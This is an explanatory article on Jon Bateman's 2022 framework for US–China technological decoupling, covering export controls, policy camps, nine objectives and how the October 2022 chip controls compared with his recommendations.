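# Jon Bateman's 2022 framework for US–China technological decoupling

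## What is technological decoupling, and what strategy did Bateman propose for it?

Technological decoupling is a reduction in the flow of technology products, services and inputs between the United States and China. Inputs include components, raw materials, know-how, skilled workers and money, since each country's technology companies earn revenue and raise capital in the other. Governments can order decoupling through measures such as export controls and visa bans, and companies, investors and universities can choose it. In *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Jon Bateman (2022) uses the word for the partial reduction that began in the mid-2010s. Some people use it for a complete break between the two countries, which Bateman notes only a few radical voices favoured. He focuses mainly on digital technology, along with hardware such as chips, drones and telecommunications equipment.

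The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published Bateman's report on 25 April 2022. According to NSI's *US-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), the summary of a talk he gave that December, Bateman had previously worked in the US Defense Department as a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, director for cyber strategy implementation in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and special assistant to General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

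The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported the research and writing of Bateman's report. A grant from Schmidt Futures, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, supported editing and dissemination, and Schmidt wrote the foreword. Many people in Washington had told him that some separation from China was necessary but that it should not go too far. He agreed but found this vague, since it could mean cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent. Schmidt praised the report but disagreed with Bateman's view that warfare built around artificial intelligence (AI) was probably still a long way off. The two were closer on strategy, and Bateman names a report by the China Strategy Group, which Schmidt led with Jared Cohen, as a leading statement of Bateman's own position.

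Bateman (2020) made some of the argument earlier in *On Decoupling*, a short essay published that September. He objected that the metaphor suggests unplugging a cable, when the two countries' technologies are so intertwined that nobody can separate them without causing damage. He also wrote that US leaders had avoided hard questions, including whether they wanted to maximise American prosperity and security or to contain China's rise. The 2022 report attributes their interest in decoupling to two changes in thinking: officials came to see China as the main long-term threat from another state, and they stopped treating technology as a matter for the market alone. The United States had faced similar challenges from the Soviet Union, a geopolitical adversary, and Japan, a technological competitor. China was both at once, with an economy about 70 percent the size of America's.

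### The legal tools

Bateman divides US policy into defensive and offensive measures. Defensive measures, or technology controls, are government restrictions on technology ties with China. Offensive measures strengthen America's own technology, for example through research funding and education.

Among the controls, the Entity List has grown most visibly. The Commerce Department uses it to name foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation almost any US-origin product must first get a licence, which officials may presume they should refuse. Bateman counted 130 entries based in China or Hong Kong in January 2018 and 532 in March 2022, a rise from 14 to 29 percent of the whole list. They included leading firms in several industries, such as Huawei in telecommunications, SenseTime in AI,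 SMIC in chips and DJI in drones. The count includes subsidiaries, affiliates and variant names, so one firm can account for several entries. *Key Takeaways From “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”* (2022), Bateman's two-page companion to the report, omits this caveat and describes the same fourfold rise as a rise in the number of companies.

US export rules also cover foreign-made goods in two cases. The first is when controlled US components make up more than 25 percent of a product's market value, which is the threshold for most countries, including China. Bateman gives the example of a $1,000 Japanese computer. If it contains more than $250 worth of controlled US components, nobody may re-export it to SenseTime without a US licence.

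The other route, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods that a foreign company designed or made with certain US technology, even if they contain no US content. In 2020 the Trump administration wrote a stricter version for Huawei and more than 150 of its affiliates. Because US firms held a strong position in chip-design software and some chipmaking tools, this came close to a general ban on supplying Huawei with chips. However, the Trump and Biden administrations both granted licences that let Huawei keep buying billions of dollars' worth of less sensitive chips and other goods. Officials applied a presumption against licensing any chip meant for Huawei's 5G mobile network equipment.

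The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the treasury secretary chairs, reviews foreign purchases of US companies and can block those that threaten national security. A 2018 law extended its authority to some minority stakes in businesses that involve critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. In 2019 a Chinese company had to sell the dating app Grindr because intelligence services could have used its data to pick targets. Chinese buyers filed 60 notices with CFIUS in 2017 and 17 in 2020. Bateman attributes the fall only partly to closer scrutiny, because Chinese direct investment in the United States was shrinking overall.

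Bateman worried that different agencies hold different pieces of this tool kit, so their decisions can work at cross-purposes. He also worried that the law lets officials act on grounds as broad as "national security" or "the public interest", so they had used only a small fraction of what most of these powers allow. The rules have changed since. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts that change on hold until 10 January 2027. Another rule, announced in the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), deals with the remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries.

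### Three camps

Bateman sorts American views on how far the US government should go with such powers into three camps. He calls the scheme "admittedly crude" because the people in it do not use his labels, members of each camp disagree with one another, and the boundaries shift.

Restrictionists want deep cuts to technology ties with China. They see these ties as zero-sum, with China gaining lasting strategic advantages while Americans get little more than lower prices. They fear complacency most because they believe little time remains to prevent Chinese technological dominance. Bateman includes in this camp some human rights advocates, many national security officials, and China hawks such as Senator Tom Cotton, who has proposed a "research blockade". One of his examples is his own former superior, General Dunford, who in 2019 expressed great concern that US technology firms indirectly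 helped the Chinese military when they worked in China.

Cooperationists want to keep most ties, which they regard as good for both countries, and they fear overreaction. They include many business interests, activists who defend a borderless internet, and progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned that confrontation with China feeds militarism and bigotry at home. Their view was dominant when Barack Obama took office in 2009. By December 2022, according to NSI's summary of his talk, Bateman thought that cooperationists had almost disappeared from politics.

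Centrists, many of them think-tank analysts and moderate politicians, see costs and benefits on both sides. They want a few carefully designed controls, preferably in concert with allies, and large investment at home. They particularly fear that a gridlocked and polarised government may prove too clumsy to map supply chains, work with private companies and keep the balance they recommend. They like to describe their approach as a "small yard, high fence", a phrase that Bateman traces to the former defense secretary Robert Gates. CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) explains that the fence consists of strict trade and investment controls, and that the yard should contain only a narrow set of advanced technologies with military uses.

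The "small yard, high fence" image doesn't specify how small the yard should be. Georgetown Security Studies Review counted ten general technologies or products and five "industrial bases" inside the yard as US policy had drawn it. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that since 2022 the yard has spread to large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. The line between the camps is also unclear. Max Bessler, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who reworked Bateman's scheme in CSIS's *The Debate to Decouple*, added a fourth camp, the "separationists", who would end all business with China. He also noted that restrictionists and centrists use the same tools, so an analyst has to ignore the rhetoric and judge how restrictive each measure is. Bessler treats the growth of the Entity List as a model of centrist policy,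 but someone else could see a fourfold rise in four years as restrictionist, and neither his definitions nor Bateman's would settle the disagreement.

### Buying time

Bateman argues for the centrist position on the grounds that nobody in 2022 could reliably predict how China's intentions would change, how AI or quantum computing would affect the balance of power, or which side other countries would take. He treats the disagreement among the camps as itself a reason for small steps. In his view, a government that cannot predict these things should try to gain time and prefer policies that keep its options open.

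Offensive measures pass that test whatever happens. New suppliers, research and trained workers would make a full break with China cheaper if one became necessary. If most ties survive, the same investments would help US firms compete in a world market, and they would raise American productivity even if China did not exist. The US government also has far more influence over American technology than over China's. But these measures work slowly, because education and research take years to produce results.

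Controls work quickly, and the president can often impose them without new legislation. But they can deprive US companies and universities of customers, suppliers and staff. They can also be imprecise and frighten people away from activity that nobody meant to stop. Sometimes they are futile, most obviously when firms in other countries can sell China the same thing.

Bateman therefore gives controls a supporting role. He argues that the US government should impose new ones where China seems close to securing a unique, strategically significant and long-lasting advantage, and use the resulting delay to let its own investments mature. In other cases, he would mostly leave technological ties with China in place. Bateman wrote in the companion summary that existing controls needed fine-tuning but no dramatic increase.

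Bateman also favours restraint because other dangers may become critical sooner. The world had years, not decades, to avoid catastrophic climate change, so a government should be wary of shutting out Chinese solar cells, wind turbines and batteries. Chinese undergraduates pose little security risk, and the billions of dollars they pay in tuition in effect subsidise Americans' education.

Bateman's model case is 5G equipment. A country that buys a 5G network keeps it for many years, which gives the supplier a lasting foothold and influence. Until 2019, the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE appeared set to dominate the world market. The US government responded with the Entity List, the special foreign direct product rule, criminal charges against Huawei and its finance chief, and a diplomatic campaign to persuade other countries not to buy Chinese equipment. To limit the damage, it also paid small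 US carriers to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, helped finance purchases of Western equipment abroad, and let US chipmakers keep some of Huawei's business.

Bateman judged the result of the 5G restrictions "reasonably successful". Several major countries turned away from Chinese 5G equipment, and European manufacturers gained. Most important to him, the delay gave O-RAN more time to develop. This open design for mobile networks would free carriers from dependence on a single supplier and create openings for US firms. The first two results had already happened when he wrote, but O-RAN was still a prospect, so the case showed that controls can gain time but not how useful that time would be. He expected few other technologies to justify so many restrictions.

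Restrictionists can accept every step of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because it depends on the assumption that waiting carries little risk. If time to act is running out in many fields at once, a government that waits until China is visibly close to a lasting lead may act too late. Bateman had conceded part of this point in 2020, when he wrote that narrow controls might fail to keep technologies with both civilian and military uses out of China. In 2022 he responded by betting that, over a long contest, the health of American innovation would matter more than short delays to China's.

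Cooperationists emphasize the drawbacks of controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, argued that broad limits on sales of commercial chips to China would put America's lead at risk. On that view, some controls weaken the industry they are supposed to give more time to advance. China can also use that time. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) describes a pattern in which the United States imposes constraints and China adapts. Yet the commentary takes a position close to Bateman's, calling for strict controls on real chokepoints, such as the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and faster investment at home.

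### Keeping control of the process

Bateman's second argument is that decoupling could gain momentum of its own. The US government began this round of decoupling, and for some years others mostly reacted, which let American officials decide how far to go. He did not expect that to last, because each new control gives others reasons to cut ties on their own. He describes four feedback loops through which a moderate policy could turn into something "broader, faster, and messier".

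The first is pre-emptive withdrawal. Companies, investors and universities that expect more controls may pull out on their own terms before an abrupt order forces them to. In July 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against six Chinese researchers for hiding their ties to the Chinese military. More than 1,000 other Chinese researchers then reportedly left the United States. An unnamed US official told the *Washington Post* that nobody had expected an exodus of that size. James Mulvenon, a specialist on Chinese technology threats, doubted that there had been 1,000 active researchers with military links in the United States. He thought many might have left for fear of losing their fellowships. The department later dropped the charges against five of the six but still counted the departures as successful deterrence.

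Bateman thinks the episode casts doubt on the government's ability to foresee the effects of its actions. It is weaker evidence that the indictments alone drove people out, because two months earlier President Trump had barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its effort to draw civilian technology into military use. Officials went on to revoke more than 1,000 visas under that order.

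The same order illustrates the second loop, the chilling effect of vague rules. Agencies like to announce broad powers and then decide cases individually and in private. This keeps them flexible and makes loopholes harder for an adversary to find, which a restrictionist would consider a good reason for vagueness. But the visa order did not specify which affiliations counted. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated, with low confidence, that it would exclude 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Bateman argues that because of this uncertainty, many Chinese students will not apply, and universities will turn away people who would have received a visa. Those students go elsewhere, and over the years that may become the normal choice.

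The third loop is Chinese retaliation. Up to 2022 Beijing had mostly answered in kind. It set up an "unreliable entities list" after the US government began to use the Entity List more heavily. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China added 11 US organisations to its list in April 2025 and has since suspended those measures. Bateman's example of a spiral begins with the US order that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sell the app. Less than a year later China pressed the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange, with a similar argument about data security. Several US senators then cited DiDi when they demanded a faster removal of all Chinese companies from American exchanges. Bateman grants that Beijing probably had several motives, so the TikTok order's effect on China's treatment of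 DiDi is less clear than DiDi's effect on the senators. He also accepts that the harm China would do to itself deters it from retaliating. Still, China could go much further, for instance by restricting the rare earth metals that many technologies require and that it nearly monopolises.

The fourth loop operates through American politics and produces what Bateman calls "a one-way ratchet", in which controls on China are easy to impose and hard to lift. A president who loosens a control looks weak, and Congress has repeatedly turned optional measures into legal requirements. President Biden kept Trump's tariffs and the special rule for Huawei, though both were highly controversial when Trump introduced them. Controls also change who takes part in the debate. If an import ban drives the American resellers of a Chinese product out of business, they stop lobbying for trade, while companies that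 sell to the security agencies gain customers and influence.

This is in tension with his first argument. Buying time keeps options open only if a later government can loosen the controls once the investments have produced results, or once China looks less threatening. If controls are as hard to loosen as Bateman fears, each one removes some of the freedom it was supposed to protect. A cooperationist could reasonably conclude that even narrow controls need much stronger justification than he requires. Bateman draws a milder conclusion: controls should be narrow and precise, and the government should explain its aims, and even some of its criteria, to companies, universities and foreign governments, including China's.

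Bateman admits that American leaders dislike giving up discretion and that no administration can easily bind the next. Fulcrum's *The “Small Yard, High Fence” Mirage* predicts that the US government will be unable to keep targeted controls separate from general decoupling. Keeping them separate depends partly on having a boundary to announce, and Bateman spends most of the report drawing one, under nine policy objectives.

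## How does the framework decide which technologies to restrict?

Bateman separates nine objectives and gives each its own standard for when the government should impose controls. He does this because officials often treat every worry about Chinese technology as a single problem. An agency can't tell from phrases such as "technology competition" and "supply chain security" which American interest is at risk, and a control that protects one interest may do nothing for another. Five of the objectives concern national security, two concern the economy, and two are ancillary, meaning that they influence technology policy although their aims lie outside technology.

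| Objective | Standard for controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *National security* | | |
| Keep a military edge over China | Slow China's acquisition of technologies that could defeat US defence planning objectives | Consider controls on hardware for drone swarms |
| Limit espionage | Deny China inside access to personal data that it cannot easily get elsewhere and whose loss is hard to remedy | Block sales of US genetics firms to Chinese buyers, but allow sales of firms that hold location data |
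| Prevent sabotage in a crisis | Keep China out of systems whose failure could disrupt major military operations or cause mass casualties or evacuations | Restore the ban on large Chinese power transformers |
| Limit influence operations | Stop China from swinging a federal election or badly damaging trust in elections or pandemic measures | Allow Chinese ownership of TikTok pending further analysis |
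| Deny support for repression | Avoid complicity in China's repression of minorities, and discourage trade in repressive technology | Sanction technology companies that support security operations in Xinjiang |
| *Economic* | | |
| Counter unfair practices and theft of intellectual property | Tie controls to a full strategy for the world trading system | Reconcile America's support for open trade with its own technology barriers |
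| Compete and lead in strategic industries | Prevent long-term Chinese dominance of the industries with the largest economic impact and some link to national security | Keep controls on 5G equipment, but generally avoid them for AI software and smartphones |
| *Ancillary* | | |
| Gain general leverage over China | Bargain with controls only in rare cases that could advance supreme US interests | Consider trading Huawei sanctions for cuts in Chinese emissions |
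| Shape domestic narratives | Raise awareness of threats while keeping politics out as far as possible | Use regular agency procedures instead of executive orders |

Bateman reaches each standard the same way. He considers the risks and benefits of technology ties with China, then the downsides of controls and whether they would work. From this comparison, he draws a line between technologies that warrant controls and those that do not, and adds the offensive measures the objective needs.

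On espionage, for example, the risk is that Beijing can make Chinese companies hand over Americans' personal data, which its spies could use to identify or blackmail US officials. But the most damaging known thefts, such as those from the US Office of Personnel Management and the Marriott hotel chain, were remote hacks that apparently required no Chinese company inside the system. Beijing can also buy a great deal of personal data from brokers. Bateman would therefore restrict access to data that is both scarce and hard to replace. Genetic data qualifies, because nobody can change their genes after a breach, but phone location data does not. Bateman thinks the forced sale of Grindr made sense because the app held information such as users' HIV status, which China could find in few other places. The sale probably did little to protect location data, since a Norwegian government report found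 in 2021 that the app's new American owners routinely shared users' locations with many other companies. The corresponding offensive measure is a national privacy and cybersecurity law, which would make both kinds of data harder to steal or buy.

Many of the recommendations describe how to decide on restrictions rather than which ones to adopt. Bateman expects agencies with classified information to reach their own conclusions, and he offers his case studies as illustrations. He also notes that restrictionists and cooperationists could use the same structure to frame their own arguments. This weakens his claim that working through the nine objectives strengthens the case for a centrist strategy. He weighed the costs and benefits in line with that strategy from the start, so it is unsurprising that the results support it.

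### Keeping a military edge

The Pentagon fears that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), will obtain useful technology through American business and research ties, whether legally through joint ventures or illegally through hacking. Defence leaders say they aim to keep a "competitive edge", which Bateman considers too vague to guide controls. Nearly all technology has some military use, and the US military sees itself as competing with China in everything from a possible Pacific war to defence diplomacy in Africa. Trying to control every relevant technology would therefore mean cutting all technology ties, which would damage the economy that pays for American defence.

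Bateman also doubts that the United States can keep its current military edge, whatever it does. China would fight close to home, its defence budget would probably keep growing faster than America's, and it has more at stake in Taiwan. He therefore expects economic and diplomatic tools to matter more over time, and he opposes controls that sacrifice them for small, immediate military gains.

The procedure he proposes starts from particular conflicts:

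1. The Defense Department takes its classified planning scenarios, which set out priority missions. His hypothetical example is helping to defend or resupply Taiwan.
2. For each scenario, it identifies the new Chinese capabilities that would most increase the chance of the US mission failing.
3. Intelligence agencies independently assess how likely the PLA is to acquire each technology and use it effectively, and how far China depends on foreign help to do so.
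4. Regulators consider whether controls would work.
5. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House, leads a review of side effects, including economic and diplomatic ones.

Planners can be fairly concrete about the next five or ten years, because most of the important technologies already exist, at least in theory. Over several decades they would have to guess what both militaries will look like, so Bateman sets a higher threshold for controls on early-stage technologies. Under his procedure, the Pentagon explains its concerns and other agencies decide whether a control's benefits outweigh its harms. He defended a similar division of labour in his December 2022 talk, where, according to NSI, he urged the Pentagon to explain the security implications of emerging technologies and to follow the wider debate without trying to lead it.

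Bateman argues that categories like "AI" are too widespread to control and too general for anyone to assess their military effect. He wants to prevent decisions like one the Defense Department made in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. It designated the electronics company Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese Military Company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence was that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI and that a Chinese ministry had once given it public recognition. A federal judge blocked the designation.

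Drone swarms, large groups of cheap drones that coordinate their own movements, are a more specific target. Many analysts fear that China could use them to overwhelm aircraft carriers. If they are right, swarms could decide an important battle, but controls might not stop China from developing them. China's commercial drone industry is mostly home-grown, and when the Commerce Department put the drone maker DJI on the Entity List in December 2020, the industry analyst David Benowitz, formerly of DJI, did not expect a severe effect. Swarming was still in development, however, and might have its own chokepoints, such as high-quality short-range communication equipment, if China did not already lead in it. Software for interpreting camera images would be harder to withhold, because companies in many countries develop it and researchers publish much of the underlying work. Bateman therefore recommends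 only that officials consider controls on the hardware, and he leaves the intelligence agencies to judge whether the PLA could put working swarms into service.

Bateman's main concern about restricting supercomputers is side effects. For decades the US government restricted exports of finished machines and allowed sales to China only for non-military purposes. China then began to build its own, so US officials turned to the Entity List, which cuts organisations off from American components as well as complete machines. They first listed organisations that the PLA owned or controlled. After 2015 they expanded the list greatly, and by 2022 it covered nearly all the major Chinese chip designers, manufacturers and operators in the field. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified this by arguing that supercomputing is vital for developing many, perhaps almost all, modern weapons. But supercomputers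 are also used to forecast the weather, support medical research and help manage electricity grids.

Bateman accepts that controls on components work better now that China builds its own supercomputers. But he warns that, in switching to these controls, the US government went from opposing China's military use of supercomputers to in effect opposing Chinese supercomputing as a whole, without publicly acknowledging the shift. This could hinder joint work on climate models, or encourage Beijing to withhold some general-purpose technology that it dominates. He asks the Biden administration to review the restrictions but does not propose a narrower version. One may be hard to design, because the same components can be used in a weather centre's computer and a weapons laboratory's.

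### Military AI and Schmidt's dissent

Bateman also thought it too early for broad controls on AI for military reasons. He expected the outcome of any war over Taiwan in the next few years to depend on China's skill at amphibious assault, the readiness of Taiwan's forces, the will of Taiwan's people and the position of US forces in the region. AI, he wrote, "would certainly not be decisive". He cites a study of Chinese military contracts, which found that the most promising uses so far were back-office tasks such as intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The same study found that American companies were inadvertently helping China's military AI through gaps in export controls. Bateman mentions this only in an endnote, and says that closing the gaps would be difficult and have drawbacks.

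Bateman also draws on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. The commission expected AI to become important enough to change the outcome of a battle "in the coming decades". Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, nevertheless expects AI warfare sooner than Bateman does. He gives no date or reasons in his foreword to Bateman's report.

Bateman prioritizes American innovation over briefly delaying China because he expects a long contest, in which controls become less likely to hold China back over time. If AI were about to decide wars, a short delay could matter a great deal, and the same harm to American companies and universities would be easier to justify.

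Bateman expects the military balance to depend more on modernising US forces than on technology controls. He wants weapons that are cheaper and more likely to survive an attack, new plans for fighting an opponent of similar strength, and better cybersecurity at defence contractors.

### Choosing strategic industries

The economic objective addresses the danger that Chinese companies might outcompete American ones even if China gave up every unfair trade practice. Bateman thinks the United States could prosper without leading in every important industry, but he wants to prevent Chinese dominance so strong that it shuts American companies out of many markets for a long time. Even then, he would weigh the cost of controls to American companies, which also lose business to European and Asian rivals if the United States acts alone.

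It is also hard to predict which industries will matter. A 1995 White House list of critical technologies included virtual reality software but omitted personal mobile devices, which already existed. The Trump administration's 2020 list had only twenty entries, but some were as broad as "Energy Technologies". The Biden administration added useful subcategories in 2022 but told readers not to treat the list as priorities for policy or funding.

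As one alternative, Bateman suggests that officials look for technologies that rate highly on economic value, defensibility and urgency of control. A technology's economic value may come from exports, the size of the companies it will produce, or its effects on other industries, as with advanced batteries. It is defensible if a market leader can hold its position for a long time, perhaps because a network becomes more useful as more people join or because newcomers would face very high costs. Control is urgent if developments in the next five to ten years could let China lock in long-term dominance. Bateman sets no weights or cut-offs and says agencies could measure each quality in various ways.

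The work Bateman recommends to officials includes *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), in which Ding and Dafoe argue that leaders should call an asset strategic when it has "important rivalrous externalities". An externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker has no reason to take into account, and it is rivalrous when it bears on competition between states. On this theory, governments should step in where companies and military organisations would not on their own do what is best for society. Bateman's test has no such condition. An industry could be valuable, defensible and urgent even if private companies already had every reason to protect their lead, and he doesn't say whether the government should still intervene in that case. Ding and Dafoe present their framework as a vocabulary for debates about strategic assets, not a way to settle them. Bateman's test is also only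 a vocabulary for such debates, because it has no cut-off points.

Advanced chips have obvious economic value, since almost all modern activity depends on chips and the most advanced ones are used for machine learning. The know-how for making them is also harder to copy than software because much of it is built into physical equipment. The case for urgency is weaker. Bateman reports that most experts placed China about a decade behind the United States and its allies in key aspects of chip design and manufacturing. Partly for this reason, and partly because US chip firms earn much of their revenue in China, he would restrict only the most advanced technology. He supported American pressure on the Netherlands to block exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, because they would help China make 5- and 7-nanometre chips, well beyond its existing abilities.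 But on a strict reading, even advanced chips might fail his test of urgency, because China could catch up without becoming dominant.

Bateman would let American firms keep selling commodity chips to China, since these sales preserve their market share and pay for research. For example, he approved of licences to sell automotive chips to Huawei. Smartphones are also valuable, but no country is likely to gain a lasting hold on the market, because many companies can make similar phones and prices and market shares change gradually. Bateman therefore opposed adding Honor, a phone maker spun off from Huawei, to the Entity List. Republican members of Congress wanted it listed, arguing that it worked in a strategic sector.

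AI software may have more economic value than any of these, but Bateman doubted that anyone could defend a lead in it, because researchers publish openly and algorithms and training data are relatively easy to steal or copy. Know-how that spreads this easily is also hard to control, so neither country can keep it from the other for long. He also saw no signs that China was close to dominating the industry. China could pool large stores of data with less concern for privacy and had cheap labour to prepare them, but the United States still produced better research and had better access to data from Western markets. He thought China might at best gain a modest, temporary lead in a few areas such as facial recognition.

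Bateman identifies two bottlenecks in AI where one country might gain an outsized advantage: chips and the small pool of leading scientists and engineers. Many of the most promising breakthroughs had come from a few individuals and companies, such as Google's sister company DeepMind. For talent, he recommends recruitment rather than controls. He argues that the United States should attract the best researchers, including Chinese ones, and should not let visa rules drive them away unless there is a clear security threat. His offensive measures for strategic industries serve the same purpose: more federal research funding, better scientific education and stronger enforcement of competition law.

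### Bargaining, openness and secrecy

Bateman wants the president to tell agencies and negotiators not to use technology controls as bargaining chips in unrelated disputes. He would allow exceptions for a handful of supreme priorities, such as climate change, but the president should first ask intelligence agencies and negotiators how likely the tactic is to win valuable concessions. Bateman cites ZTE as a cautionary example. The US government had punished the company for breaking sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but Trump gave it a reprieve to help his trade talks with China. Bateman thinks this made sense in theory, because the talks offered a rare chance to change China's subsidies and its pressure on foreign firms to share technology. But Trump settled for lesser gains, such as larger Chinese purchases of American farm products, and China and others came to see the Entity List as a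 tool of power politics instead of a security measure. Bargaining over Huawei to win climate concessions could damage the list's credibility in the same way, but Bateman thinks those concessions would be worth it.

Credibility is also why Bateman wants the government to explain its decisions. He criticises a Commerce Department rule, in force since March 2021, that lets officials review and ban almost any widely used Chinese digital technology under vague criteria. He asks the department to publish more detailed criteria and to declare "safe harbors", areas it will leave alone. He also objects that the department, in explaining DJI's place on the Entity List, gave so little detail about the company's part in human rights abuses that people could suspect the stated reason was a pretext.

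For strategic industries, however, he says the government should probably keep its framework "confidential or classified". He also says new controls should have a national security justification, even if economic competition first led officials to consider them. His reason is that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules do not let a country restrict trade in an industry simply because it is economically important, while the United States claims a broad exception for national security. If the United States announced an economic test, China and other countries would probably accuse it of a flagrant attack on WTO principles, and they would protect more of their own industries.

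Bateman asks the government to publish its aims but only some of its criteria, and his standard for strategic industries requires a link to national security. The official justification for a control therefore need not be false, but it can be incomplete. A company that knew only the security reason for a control could not work out which technologies officials might restrict next, and Bateman says this kind of uncertainty deters harmless business.

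Secrecy might not satisfy foreign governments either. They can read Bateman's advice in a public report, and Raimondo had already told Congress that the Entity List could "level the playing field for the American worker". Bateman warns elsewhere that the WTO system would mean almost nothing if "national security" came to include economic security. Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all invoked a similar national security exception since 2016.

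Safe harbours could solve part of the problem. The government could promise not to restrict smartphones and commodity chips, and it would not have to reveal how it ranks industries. Companies that make these products could then plan with confidence. Companies whose products are more likely to face restrictions, such as advanced chips or drones, would still have to guess whether they will be affected.

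## Did the October 2022 chip controls follow the framework?

On 16 September 2022, less than five months after Bateman's report came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for US export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the government had previously used a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Under that approach, China can buy better technology as America's own improves. Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it.

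Protecting technology came third in Sullivan's four-part strategy, after investing in research and industry and recruiting talent, and before working with allies. He pointed to the CHIPS Act, which had just provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. Bateman had also put domestic investment first, but he saw controls only as a way to gain time. Sullivan said the controls on Russia earlier that year had shown that such measures could also harm adversaries and even weaken them on the battlefield.

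The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rules on 7 October. Six days later, at a public briefing, the bureau linked them to Sullivan's phrase, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the licence requirements, which fall into four groups:

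- **Advanced chips.** Sellers need a licence to send the fastest AI chips, or computers that contain them, to anyone in China.
- **Supercomputers.** Sellers also need one for many less advanced chips and other goods if they know that the goods are for a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defines this as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.
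- **Chipmaking.** The rules cover specified advanced tools, components for Chinese companies that build such tools, and almost anything American for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.
- **Help from US persons.** Americans need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they supply no American goods.

According to the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the controls apply to factories that make logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory chips at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with 128 or more layers. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories owned by multinational companies.

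Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Bateman's at Carnegie, explains in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022) that the rule on US persons covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone who lives in the United States, and US companies. The rule immediately forced the leading toolmakers to stop servicing their equipment in Chinese factories, where many machines need maintenance every couple of days.

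The threshold for AI chips has two conditions, and a chip needs a licence only if it meets both. One concerns processing power. The seller takes the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each operation. The result must be at least 4,800. The other concerns the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which must be at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's specifications for two of its AI chips show how this works:

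| | A100 | A800 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | |
| Processing score | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Speed of links to other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Licence needed for China? | Yes | No | |

Nvidia offered the A800 to Chinese customers within weeks of the rules. It calculates as fast as the A100, but its slower links keep it below the second threshold. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that officials set that threshold to restrict chips that data centres network together to train and run large AI models. They wanted to spare powerful chips that work alone, such as those in video game consoles. But slower links only make a network of chips less efficient, so Chinese companies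 could still train large models on A800s. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test a year later.

### Which chips, and which buyers?

The October rules also broadly fit Bateman's advice to deny China the most advanced chip technology while letting US firms sell it commodity chips. Officials set numerical limits that a seller can check against the manufacturer's brochure, rather than trying to restrict "AI" as a whole, which Bateman considered too broad a category to control. This agreement isn't evidence that officials drew on his report, since he wrote that experts broadly supported substantial controls on semiconductors.

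The bureau defined advanced technology more broadly than Bateman did. The lithography machines he wanted to keep out of China would have taken it well beyond its existing abilities, but the bureau's thresholds for factories covered technology that China already had. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, was producing 14-nanometre chips, which Intel had first mass-produced in 2014. Allen concludes that the administration was trying to push China's abilities below their current level, and to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line and the most advanced factories of the memory-chip maker YMTC out of business. Apple had recently considered YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

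Bateman's strategy can justify blocking China's next step if that step would bring it close to a lasting advantage, but it offers much less support for closing factories that were years behind the leaders. The bureau gave a different reason for urgency. It introduced the equipment controls without first seeking public comment because China was already using advanced chips for military purposes.

The rules also cover every buyer in China. As Allen points out, even a US company can no longer buy the best AI chips for a data centre there. Bateman had asked the administration to review its restrictions on Chinese supercomputing, but the bureau extended them. The bureau's definition of a supercomputer depends on the machine's speed and size, regardless of its purpose. The bureau also tightened access to foreign-made goods for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including several universities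 and seven national supercomputing centres.

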